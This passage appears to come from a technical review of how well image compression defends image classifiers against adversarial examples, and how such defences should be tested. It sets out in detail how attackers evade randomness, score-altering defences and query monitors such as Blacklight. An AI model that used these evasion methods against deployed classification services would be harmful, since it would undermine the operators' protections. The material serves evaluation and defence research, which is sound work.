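White-box PGD did not reduce Hyperprior's accuracy, yet the unaware attack, which uses no knowledge of the compressor, reduced it by 30 points. To confirm that gradient masking caused this difference, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 79.22% with the random gradient and 78.92% with the real one.

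But 48.76% is still a large overestimate of Hyperprior's robustness, because the trained imitation reduced accuracy to 0.98%. That result also suggests that Hyperprior's resistance to label-only attacks reflects the attacks' limits. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini's aware attack needed a typical change of about 9 levels per value, whereas the trained imitation succeeded on nearly every picture with at most 4. (The classifiers differed, and the compression strength may have too.)

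For CRDR, by contrast, transferred perturbations overstate robustness. The unaware attack lowered high-realism CRDR's accuracy by only 2 points, while white-box PGD lowered it by 26. An evaluator who used only the unaware attack would also wrongly rank JPEG first, with 65.68% accuracy to CRDR's 59.80%. Under the strongest attacks, accuracy fell to 5.19% with JPEG and 34.50% with CRDR.

The gap was wider still in the April 2025 paper by Räber and colleagues, which used ten easily distinguished classes. With HiFiC in front of ViT and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 98% under perturbations made on the classifier alone and 8% when the gradients also passed through HiFiC. A transfer attacker usually has only an imperfect substitute for the target's classifier, so a test with ordinary transferred images would probably overstate a realistic compressor's robustness even more.

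### What more steps do

White-box PGD took only ten steps in the main results. Räber and colleagues repeated it with more steps on 5,000 pictures, again with ResNet-50 at 4/255:

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell by nearly half. Realism still helped, since 31% of correct classifications remained correct after 400 steps at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism. The curve is almost flat by the end, so more steps of the same attack would probably gain little, though a different attack might gain more.

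The attack using gradients from a trained imitation of CRDR took 100 steps and left 47.62% accuracy. When white-box PGD, which uses CRDR's own gradients, was also given 100 steps, it left 20.84%. The imitation's gradients were therefore a much poorer substitute for CRDR's than the main table suggests.

The paper compares CRDR's ten-step figure of 35.88% with 33.20% for an older adversarially trained classifier and 42.15% for a diffusion-based defence, and describes CRDR's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion defences. At 100 steps, CRDR's figure is well below both of those.

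Newer adversarially trained classifiers do far better. Räber and colleagues tested eleven of them, and their accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 58.00% to 70.66% without a compressor. Most are larger than ResNet-50, so training isn't the only difference. Putting CRDR, a realistic compressor, in front of these already robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one by 4 to 6 points.

### Is realism just better gradient masking?

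Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain why realistic compressors are harder to attack, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that masking is a small part of the explanation.

CRDR's gradients contain useful information. With 400 steps and a budget of 16/255, white-box PGD reduced high-realism CRDR to 1.30%, while Hyperprior, whose gradients are useless, stayed at 77.84%. This doesn't show that CRDR's gradients are accurate, because a poor search direction may find a mistake within a large budget but miss the ones within a small budget.

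The standard deviation of the classifier's loss around a picture, a measure of how rough the loss is, was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Adding the compressor made the loss about six times as rough, but raising the realism setting did not make it rougher.

The adaptive realism attack gives a more direct comparison. At 8/255, attacking high-realism CRDR with its own gradients left 24.32% accuracy, while using gradients computed at a much lower realism setting left 21.18%. Low-realism CRDR was most vulnerable to its own gradients, which left 8.60%. High realism therefore seems to make the gradients slightly less useful to an attacker, but the effect was only about 3 points. The two versions were still more than 12 points apart when each was attacked with the gradients that worked best against it.

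Repeated compression is a much clearer case of gradient masking. Against a defence that applied JPEG 50 times, an attack at 8/255 left accuracy at 67.92% when it computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but at 7.10% when it used gradients from a single round. The latter is close to the 5.50% for a defence that applied JPEG once. The best attack on repeated CRDR also computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used. According to the paper's appendix, CRDR does mask its gradients to some extent.

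A difference in the number of attack steps probably explains one result that Räber and colleagues interpret as masking. At 16/255, the attack using the trained imitation reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 7.98% in 100 steps, while white-box PGD reduced it only to 13.93% in ten. With 100 steps, PGD reduced it to 2.54%.

A score-based attack on the whole pipeline would be a useful independent check, but the August paper reports neither that nor a label-only attack in its main tables or appendix. It mentions ZOO (score-based) and the Boundary Attack (label-only) only as background.

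### A rival explanation from diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is the defence most similar to realistic compression. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the canonical defence of this kind. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming picture to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. Like HiFiC or CRDR, it gives the classifier a natural-looking picture that differs slightly from the original.

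*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found no consistent relation between how natural a purifier's output is and how robust the defence is, although we would expect one if realism were what made such defences robust. Purification brought the images' FID closer to that of clean images, but across purifiers and noise levels, a better FID did not reliably go with better accuracy under attack.

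Purification also did not restore the original images. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average l2 distance between the adversarial images and the clean ones from 1.08 to 3.64.

Liu and Wei propose that robustness depends on how far the purifier shrinks the *difference* between two inputs. For a clean picture x, a small random change η and a purifier f, they compute

shrinkage ratio = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ ÷ ‖η‖

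They call this the "compression rate", but it has nothing to do with file size. A purifier can change a picture a lot and still have a low ratio, provided its outputs for the clean and altered versions are nearly the same.

Measuring the ratio required fixing the purifier's random noise, which otherwise changes the output far more than the perturbation does. When the attack used the same fixed noise, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker not knowing the noise.

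The remaining robustness followed the ratio closely. For one purifier on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell as the amount of added noise rose:

| Noise steps | Shrinkage ratio | Accuracy, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Liu and Wei also predicted the accuracy without attacking the purifier. For each purified clean picture, they found the smallest perturbation that fooled the bare classifier. They then counted the pictures for which this perturbation was larger than the attacker's budget times the ratio. For 100 noise steps, the predicted accuracy was 26.0% and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For two other purifiers, the predictions were 40.9% (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% (measured 10.9%).

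This explanation could also apply to compressors. High-realism CRDR may resist attacks because it shrinks differences between inputs more than low-realism CRDR does, with natural-looking output as a side effect. Measuring the ratio at each realism setting would test this, but Räber and colleagues didn't measure it and Liu and Wei didn't test compressors. The ratio might also predict resistance to attack less well for a compressor, because it averages over random changes. JPEG's rounding can erase most random changes and still magnify a few that an attacker chooses.

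In Liu and Wei's analysis, a diffusion model shrinks changes that make a picture look unnatural but largely preserves changes from one natural picture to another. An attacker can exploit this by searching only among changes that keep the picture looking natural. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does this using the target's scores. It converts the picture into a diffusion model's internal representation, then adjusts that representation with NES, Square Attack or a similar method while the diffusion model turns it back into a picture.

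With 720 queries per picture, this attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. The best transfer attack in the comparison, also based on a diffusion model, reduced it to 17.7%. None of the classifiers had a compressor, and the attack doesn't limit the final change to the pixels, so these figures aren't comparable with those for attacks limited to 4/255. But a realistic compressor may not remove changes of this kind, so the attack is worth trying against CRDR.

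### Query attacks on purifiers

A few researchers have run query attacks against diffusion purification, and those attacks look weak. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy was about 89% on clean pictures, 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack. It fell to 46.88% under the paper's own attack, which uses gradients through the whole purifier. On a second diffusion purifier, accuracy under the same three attacks was 81.29%, 81.68% and 54.69%.

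The query attacks probably failed largely because of the purifier's random noise, but the query budget may matter too. Kang and colleagues don't state theirs, but *Purify++* (2023), which tested another diffusion purifier, allowed SPSA 1,280 queries. The SPSA attack that reduced JPEG to 0% in 2018 used 16,384 queries for each step, more than twelve times as many.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap:

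- *BiRQA* (2026) includes Square Attack, but the target is a model that compares the quality of pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 57.1% without DiffPure and 71.2% with it. DiffPure also lowered its accuracy without an attack, from 79.4% to 74.1%.
- *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) uses a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack. It makes the adversarial pictures on a bare ResNet-50 and purifies them afterwards, so this is a test of transfer.
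- *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers in front of vision-language models. Its attacks are pictures made on the undefended model and BPDA through the purifier.

Stronger gradient attacks have continued to lower the accuracy measured with diffusion purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports that the DiffBreak attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% with two standard purifiers. DiffBreak makes low-frequency changes designed to be hard to notice, without the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. The test used only 64 images, but zero accuracy leaves little doubt that the attack works.

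Query attacks on diffusion purifiers are rare, plausibly because the purifiers are slow. Räber and colleagues report that the purifier from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) took over 60 minutes to process 100 pictures on one graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 queries for a single picture would take more than 100 hours.

By contrast, testing CRDR against an attack that needs many queries would be practical. CRDR processed 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds on the same type of card, and ResNet-50 needed another 0.5 seconds. An attack with 10,000 queries would take about 200 seconds per picture, so a test on 1,000 pictures would take one card a little over two days. CRDR is also deterministic, so random noise would not interfere with the attack.

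## Do randomness and query monitoring make compression safer?

Randomness increases the number of queries needed to attack a compressed classifier, and monitoring can block attackers who send many similar pictures. Almost all of this protection comes from the randomness and monitoring rather than the compressor, and it does little against adversarial pictures made on another model.

### Why randomness hurts query attacks

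A query attacker submits two pictures that differ by one small change and attributes any difference in the scores to that change. This works if the compressor always gives the same output for the same picture. If the defence picks a new JPEG quality setting or adds fresh noise for each query, the two scores differ even when the attacker's change has no effect.

Suppose the randomness gives the loss a standard deviation of 0.1, and a useful change lowers the loss by 0.01. The difference between two single queries then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the attacker picks the better picture only 53% of the time. Submitting each picture n times and averaging the results reduces the noise:

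standard error of the difference = 0.1 × √(2 ÷ n)

A difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.005, which takes n = 800 queries for each picture, or 1,600 to judge one change. A budget of 10,000 queries would be enough for six changes.

The number of repeats needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change's effect on the loss. A change that lowers the loss by 0.1 needs only 8 repeats per picture, so randomness hurts Square Attack, which makes large changes, less than it hurts NES with its usual tiny probes. The attacker also doesn't have to be sure about every change. NES already averages over many random directions, and a query in a new direction reduces the noise as much as a repeat does.

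Noise added before the compressor can even help an attacker who averages over repeated queries, because it smooths the steps created by JPEG's rounding, just as the attacker's own wide probes do. Noise added after the compressor doesn't smooth them. Random quality settings smooth them less, because a coefficient at zero is midway between two rounding thresholds at every setting.

### SHIELD and its 94%

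A year after testing plain JPEG, the same group combined random compression with retraining in *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018). The defence compresses each 8 by 8 pixel block at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random. Four copies of a ResNet-50, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of those settings, then vote on the class. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks, so an attacker can't try every combination of settings.

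According to the abstract, the group's methods eliminate up to 94% of "black-box" attacks and 98% of "gray-box" attacks. The "black-box" attacker made adversarial images on the original ResNet-50, without having the retrained copies or querying the defended system, so this is a transfer attack with a very close substitute. The "gray-box" attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the compression. Neither figure covers score-based or label-only attacks.

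The 94% matches the result for DeepFool, an attack that uses gradients to search for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The last two columns show the single-step and multi-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at a strength of 4 levels.

| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | FGSM, several steps | FGSM, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
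| None | 75.59% | 9.78% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG quality 100 | 74.95% | 74.41% | 52.52% | 44.00% |
| JPEG quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.34% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.88% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

SHIELD recovered 94% of the accuracy that DeepFool had removed, but JPEG at quality 100, the mildest setting, recovered 98%. DeepFool's perturbations were so small that almost any compression erased them. Against larger perturbations, SHIELD beat JPEG at quality 20 by about 3 points, and it also lost less accuracy on clean pictures. Retraining may account for most of this advantage, since Das and colleagues report that it adds more than 7 points under strong attacks.

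They also tested the adversarial pictures on two other networks, without retraining or voting. Random blocks gave lower accuracy than the best fixed JPEG setting in seven of eight comparisons. The paper doesn't report accuracy on these pictures without compression, so it's unclear how many of the perturbations would have fooled the two networks in the first place.

### Repeated compression and restoration

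Strong compression damages the picture as well as the perturbation. *(Compress and Restore)N* (Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues, 2022) proposed repairing the damage and compressing again. The defence applies JPEG at a random quality between 20 and 60, then removes the blocky artefacts with a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures. It has three networks, for qualities of 20, 40 and 60, and uses the one closest to the quality drawn. In the main tests, it runs the cycle three times.

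Ferrari and colleagues ran two closed-box attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly without a defence. The first was NATTACK, which searches for a distribution of perturbations likely to fool the classifier. It could test 100 samples in each of 300 rounds, or about 30,000 queries. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the defence raised accuracy from 0% to 95.8%.

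The second was Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and a budget in the l2 norm:

| Defence | No attack | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |
| JPEG quality 40 | 99.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Repeated compression and restoration | 98.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |

Compression alone gave almost no protection against the two attacks tested, while the full defence looks nearly perfect. But neither attack averaged over repeated queries, which is the obvious way to counter a random defence.

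The way Ferrari and colleagues measured success also favours randomness. They collected the finished pictures from Square Attack and then classified each one with the defence in place. Square Attack normally stops at the first mistake. If it did so here, one lucky random draw may have caused that mistake, and the next draw could easily give the right class again. A real attacker can submit the same picture several times and may need only one mistake.

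### Random noise, and attackers who average

The simplest random defence adds Gaussian noise to every incoming picture. The analysis by Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, concludes that its strength depends on ν/μ, where ν is the width of the defender's noise and μ is the width of the attacker's probe. Their bound on the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to

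(ν/μ + 0.71)²

With noise of 0.02 and a probe of 0.001, for pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound is about 860 times as large as with no noise. But it is an upper bound on the number of queries needed, so the attacker may succeed with far fewer. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this criticism in *Dashed Line Defense* and point out that a defender needs a lower bound. The analysis also assumes that the loss never jumps, which is false when the defence uses JPEG compression.

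An attacker can reduce ν/μ by widening the probe. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the noise and the probe were both 0.01. Widening the probe too far makes the gradient estimate worse, and on ImageNet the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8% as the probe widened from 0.01 to 0.05. A wider probe also crosses more of JPEG's rounding thresholds, so widening it helps the attacker against both noise and compression. Combining the two defences therefore probably gives less protection than their separate results suggest.

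Qin and colleagues also tested attackers who average the results of repeated queries. The next table shows attack success rates on ImageNet pictures for an Inception-v3 defended by noise of 0.02, or about 5 pixel levels. The attacker had an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries in total, so repeating each query more times left fewer steps for the attack. SignHunter and Bandits are two other score-based attacks.

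| Attack | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| Bandits | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| SignHunter | 46.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |
| Square Attack | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

Averaging didn't help NES, whose probe was only a twentieth as wide as the noise. Even with 100,000 queries and ten repeats, it succeeded on 30.9% of pictures. But averaging made Square Attack considerably stronger with no extra queries. Qin and colleagues stress that the gain from averaging is limited and shrinks as the repeats increase. This is true, but it offers a defender little reassurance when Square Attack already succeeds on 83% of pictures.

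The defence did worse when Qin and colleagues tuned both the probe and the number of repeats for each attack. On a ResNet-50 with the same noise, NES succeeded on 75.5% of pictures and Square Attack on 89.9%. The noise lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

Noise worked better on an adversarially trained classifier, which tolerates more of it. On this classifier, noise of 0.05 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 84.1% to 61.4%, although clean accuracy was only 58.15%.

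Noise on the input can flip labels near the border between two classes, so it should hinder label-only attacks too. The paper does not cover transfer attacks. These don't compare the results of queries, so noise can help only by disrupting the finished perturbation.

### Altering the scores

Other defences leave the picture alone and change the scores that the service returns. Fu and colleagues change only the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and never the predicted label. They divide the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. If the true margin lies a fraction r of the way through an interval that starts at b, the attacker sees one of two values, depending on the strip:

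upper value = b + 6 × (0.3 + 0.7r)

lower value = b + 6 × (0.3 − 0.3r)

A better adversarial picture, meaning one with a lower true margin, looks better to the attacker among the upper displayed values but worse among the lower ones. Suppose the current picture has a true margin of 9, which the defence displays as 9.9. The attacker tries a picture with a true margin of 8.85, sees 6.9 and accepts it. Pictures with true margins of 8.1 and 8 are better still, but the defence displays them as 7.2 and 9.2, so the attacker rejects them. A better picture now looks like an improvement only if its true margin is below 6, and a small change rarely lowers the margin that much.

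Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with Square Attack, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the standard attack, they tried three adaptations. One switches to raising the loss when progress stalls. Another accepts a worse picture with a fixed probability, and the last, simulated annealing, does so with a probability that falls over time. AAA-sine is an earlier defence that distorts the margin with a smooth wave. The figures are accuracy under attack for a WideResNet-50:

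| Attack | No defence | Noise of 0.02 | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Fixed probability | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line's reported worst-case accuracy is 60.9%, higher than the worst cases of the other defences. But that figure comes from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left 58.1% accuracy on the classifier with no defence, where the standard attack left 1.6%. The 60.9% therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

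The formulas allow a stronger adaptive attack. The upper value always lies at least 30% of the way through its interval and the lower value at most 30%, so an attacker can tell from the displayed margin which formula produced it. An attacker who also knows the interval length and the constant 0.3 can then solve for r and recover the true margin from a single query, if the service returns precise scores. None of the four attacks did this.

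*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes Gradient Confusion, a defence that misdirects the attacker. For each query, the defence computes the classifier's gradients and adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient they imply points as far as possible from the true one, while the top label stays the same. The defence uses no randomness, so an attacker who averages over repeated queries gets the same misleading answer every time. It adds about 15% to the running time.

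With 1,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 0.05, Gradient Confusion reduced Square Attack's success from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, success fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, though an earlier defence, AAA, reduced it further, to 26.7%. Gradient Confusion also changes the output probabilities, which is a drawback for users who need them. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to a picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise and a stated limit of 0.5.

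Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the transformer. One that averages over ten repeats of each query succeeded on 24.0% of pictures, and one that reverses direction when progress stalls succeeded on 30.1%. If these tests used the same l-infinity budget, as seems likely, both did worse than the ordinary attack. Averaging was bound to do worse, because the answer never changes and nine in ten queries are therefore wasted. So the tests don't show how well Gradient Confusion would resist an attack designed for it.

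An attacker can get around both of these score-altering defences by ignoring the scores. Fu and colleagues say that Dashed Line neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks, and the same is true of Gradient Confusion because it also preserves the label. The label-only DPAttack succeeded on nearly every picture against an undefended classifier, within the same limits that Javeri and colleagues set for their score-based attackers. Altering the scores would not have changed any of the labels it used, and would not change the label of a transferred picture either.

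### Looking for similar queries

A service can also watch for query attacks, which send long runs of nearly identical pictures. Ordinary users seldom do this, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* introduced a monitor based on the difference. A neural network converts each picture into a short code, giving similar codes to pictures that look alike. The monitor stores the codes for each account and measures the average distance from a new query to its nearest earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the service cancels the account.

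This assumes that opening a new account requires something the attacker has in limited supply, such as a phone number or a credit card. The paper set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and probably more, because real users sometimes send several versions of one photograph.

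Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, drop the assumption about accounts and compare each query with those from all users. Blacklight works as follows:

1. Round every pixel value to a multiple of 50, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values out in one long row and compute a hash, a scrambled number that is hard to reverse, for every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values. A secret value mixed into the hash prevents attackers from predicting it.
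3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

The rounding in the first step is bit-depth reduction again, but here it only helps detect nearly identical queries. The classifier still receives the original picture.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including NES, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on four image datasets. It usually detected an attack within 2 to 7 queries, though detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. On ImageNet it flagged between 94.9% and 99.9% of each attack's queries. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The earlier monitor caught fewer than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 because it clears its history after each detection. Persistent attackers succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the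 time.

Blacklight has to clear its history too, perhaps once a day, to save storage. An attacker could stop when the service rejects a query and resume after the next reset. With HopSkipJump, the fastest of the five attacks, this took an average of 1,092 resets on CIFAR-10, or about three years at one reset a day.

Attacks that need few queries are a more serious problem. When Li and colleagues thinned the recorded attacks to ten queries each, Blacklight detected 48% of the Boundary Attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks, but at least 91% of the others. DPAttack needed only about 20 queries per picture against Google Cloud Vision.

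Attackers have also learned to make their queries look less alike. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, describes how an adaptive attack defeated Blacklight and other early monitors. It also reports weaknesses in all three newer monitors whose developers had claimed that the same attack never succeeded.

They also found that random resizing and cropping reduced the success of attacks on monitored systems by up to 26.5%. Randomness and monitoring work well together because an attacker who averages out the randomness has to submit the same picture repeatedly, which is what a monitor detects.

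Monitors that compare queries cannot detect a transfer attack that makes no queries while building the perturbation, because the service receives only one image and has no earlier version to compare it with. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges this and suggests adding adversarial training.

Attackers who train a substitute on the target's labels often make hundreds of thousands of queries, but these queries may be hard to spot. Mahmood and colleagues' procedure changes each value in a picture by about 25 levels. Blacklight rounds values to multiples of 50, so this would change about half of the rounded values, and few hashes would match. Li and colleagues leave the defence against substitute models to adversarial training.

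### Compression or the additions?

The clearest comparison comes from Ferrari and colleagues, who gave the attacker full access. The attack combined BPDA with averaging over ten random draws, at a budget of 8/255. Three rounds of compression and restoration at a fixed JPEG quality of 40 gave 31.7% accuracy, while random quality settings with matching restoration networks gave 91.4%. Repeating JPEG three times without restoration or randomness was no better than a single round.

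The 91.4% is too high, because BPDA without averaging reduced accuracy to 86.5%, and averaging over the randomness should not weaken a well-tuned attack. But the gap between fixed and random settings is so large that most of the measured protection must come from the randomness and the switching between networks. The Square Attack results support this, since JPEG alone kept only 5.9% of pictures safe at the smaller budget and none at the larger.

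Random noise, Dashed Line, Gradient Confusion and Blacklight work without a compressor, and the results above come from classifiers that don't have one. An operator who uses these defences could remove the compressor, keep their protection and regain the accuracy that compression loses on clean pictures.

Compression might weaken random-noise defences and query monitoring, because it pushes attackers towards larger changes. These stand out more clearly from random noise and alter more of the fingerprint that a monitor uses to match queries. But compression could also remove small transferred perturbations, which monitors do not detect and score-altering defences do not address. Testing Blacklight with and without JPEG, against attacks tuned for each case, would show which effect is larger.

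## How should a compression defence be tested?

Evaluators should test a compression defence against several different attacks, each adjusted to the compressor, and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. One failed attack proves little, because rounding can stop an attack without making the classifier more robust. Evaluators therefore also have to test the attacks themselves.

### Five warning signs

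Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because gradients were masked. Each has a recognisable form when the defence is a compressor.

One sign of a faulty attack is that a larger perturbation budget doesn't help. PGD through ordinary JPEG never changes the picture, so accuracy is the same at every budget. In tests by Räber and colleagues, quadrupling the budget against Hyperprior lowered accuracy by only about one point. At very small budgets, though, flat accuracy can reflect real robustness, because a change too small to push any coefficient across a rounding threshold has no effect.

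An attack with no limit on its changes should succeed on every picture, so any failures are also a sign that the attack isn't working. Carlini and colleagues point out that an l-infinity budget of 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn any picture into the same flat grey. JPEG reproduces flat grey almost exactly, so the classifier would give every picture the same label. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would be right 0.1% of the time, so a working attack should bring accuracy down to about that level or lower.

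A one-step attack may also beat a version with many steps, as happened when Das and colleagues tested SHIELD. The fast gradient sign method did more damage with several steps than with one on the undefended classifier, but less when the images were first compressed with JPEG at quality 20. Neither version took the compression into account, and the version with several steps had probably fitted its perturbations more closely to the undefended classifier, so fewer of them survived compression. In this case, the one-step attack's advantage indicates an unsuitable attack rather than a zero gradient.

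Closed-box attacks can do better than attacks that use the defended model's gradients. This suggests that the gradient attacks are not working well, since someone with full access can run either kind. It happened with Hyperprior too, where perturbations made without any knowledge of the compressor did far more damage than PGD through it.

Random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Independent noise on every pixel is a poor choice for this test because JPEG removes most of it. Coarse noise is more likely to survive compression.

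An attack can show none of these signs and still be weak. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the related criticism that most tests for gradient masking give a yes-or-no answer and ignore its degree. The degree matters for a compressor such as CRDR, whose gradients are useful but seem somewhat masked.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six automatic checks for failed attacks. The simplest computes the gradient on ten pictures and reports a problem if it is zero or missing, as it is with JPEG. They applied the checks to JPEG in front of a classifier with an extra output layer that also obstructed gradients. On 100 pictures, accuracy was 85% under a direct attack and between 51% and 74% under attacks made on the undefended model. BPDA through both JPEG and the extra layer reduced it to 1%. The extra layer may account for part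 of that gap.

Pintor and colleagues also found an error in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. The code returned the last image of each run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Compression probably makes this error more serious, because one small step can move a coefficient back across a threshold and undo a successful attack.

### What the 2019 guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to run at least one gradient-free attack and at least one label-only attack, then check that both succeed less often than the gradient attacks. They recommend label-only attacks, even though they need more queries, because a defence is less likely to block them by accident. For example, thresholding the scores can stop a score-based attack but leaves the labels available.

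The recommended substitute for a transfer attack is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. The undefended classifier is a natural choice, but an adversarially trained model or a group of models can also work well. The adversarial images should fool the substitute with high confidence, since an image that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's.

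They see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. A defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A JPEG quality setting is easy to replace, but Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini could identify it with about 70 queries, so it fails the second condition.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 164 closed-box attacks in *SoK*, note that the guidance covers evaluations where the attacker has full access, which leaves a gap for closed-box attackers. They want researchers to state, for each closed-box test, whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. Otherwise, researchers may compare their own attack with an older one that had less information and credit the difference to a better method.

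Gradient estimation can defeat a compression defence. SPSA, which estimates gradients, reduced a classifier behind JPEG to 0% accuracy when its probes were wide enough and it had enough queries. Suya and colleagues call gradient estimation "illogical" for models that aren't differentiable, which is too strong for compression defences.

Following the guidance doesn't guarantee a good test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences. Their designers had tested nearly all of them with attacks meant to account for the defence, but stronger attacks substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting attacks to a defence can't be automated. They advise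 including any preprocessing in the attack, and trying score-based or label-only attacks where the loss is hard to differentiate.

A more recent defence classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They then used a plain average to combine the defence's predictions instead of its own method, attacked this simpler model and tested the resulting pictures on the original defence. When they also used more steps, averaged over the randomness and changed the loss function, accuracy fell to 11.3%. Räber and colleagues similarly attacked 50 rounds of JPEG with gradients from a single round.

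### A test plan

A reasonable plan for a compression defence includes at least these attacks, all on the same pictures and with the same perturbation budget:

| Attack | What to adjust for the compressor | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | try the identity and a smooth or trained replacement; add steps until accuracy stops falling | PGD on the bare classifier |
| Score-based | use Square Attack, and NES or SPSA with several probe widths | the same attacks without the compressor |
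| Label-only, unaware of the compressor | lengthen the probes; try coarse noise | the same attack without the compressor |
| Label-only, aware of the compressor | steer the search with a copy of the compressor | the unaware version |
| Transfer | put the compressor in front of the substitute; average over several quality settings | the same substitute without a compressor |

The tests should include BPDA even if the defender expects only closed-box attackers, because it is the quickest way to learn whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. If BPDA finds one for nearly every picture, the defence can only make them harder to find.

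The probe widths need to span the compressor's quantisation steps. For JPEG at quality 75, widths of about 1, 4 and 10 levels per pixel value would be a sensible start. The smallest width suits the finest steps, while the larger two affect more coefficients but give a noisier estimate.

Running the label-only attack with and without knowledge of the compressor distinguishes two kinds of protection. If the attack succeeds only with that knowledge, the defence relies on the attacker not knowing the compressor. If both versions need much larger changes to the input than they do against the classifier alone, the compressor may make the classifier somewhat harder to attack, though a better attack could still overcome this.

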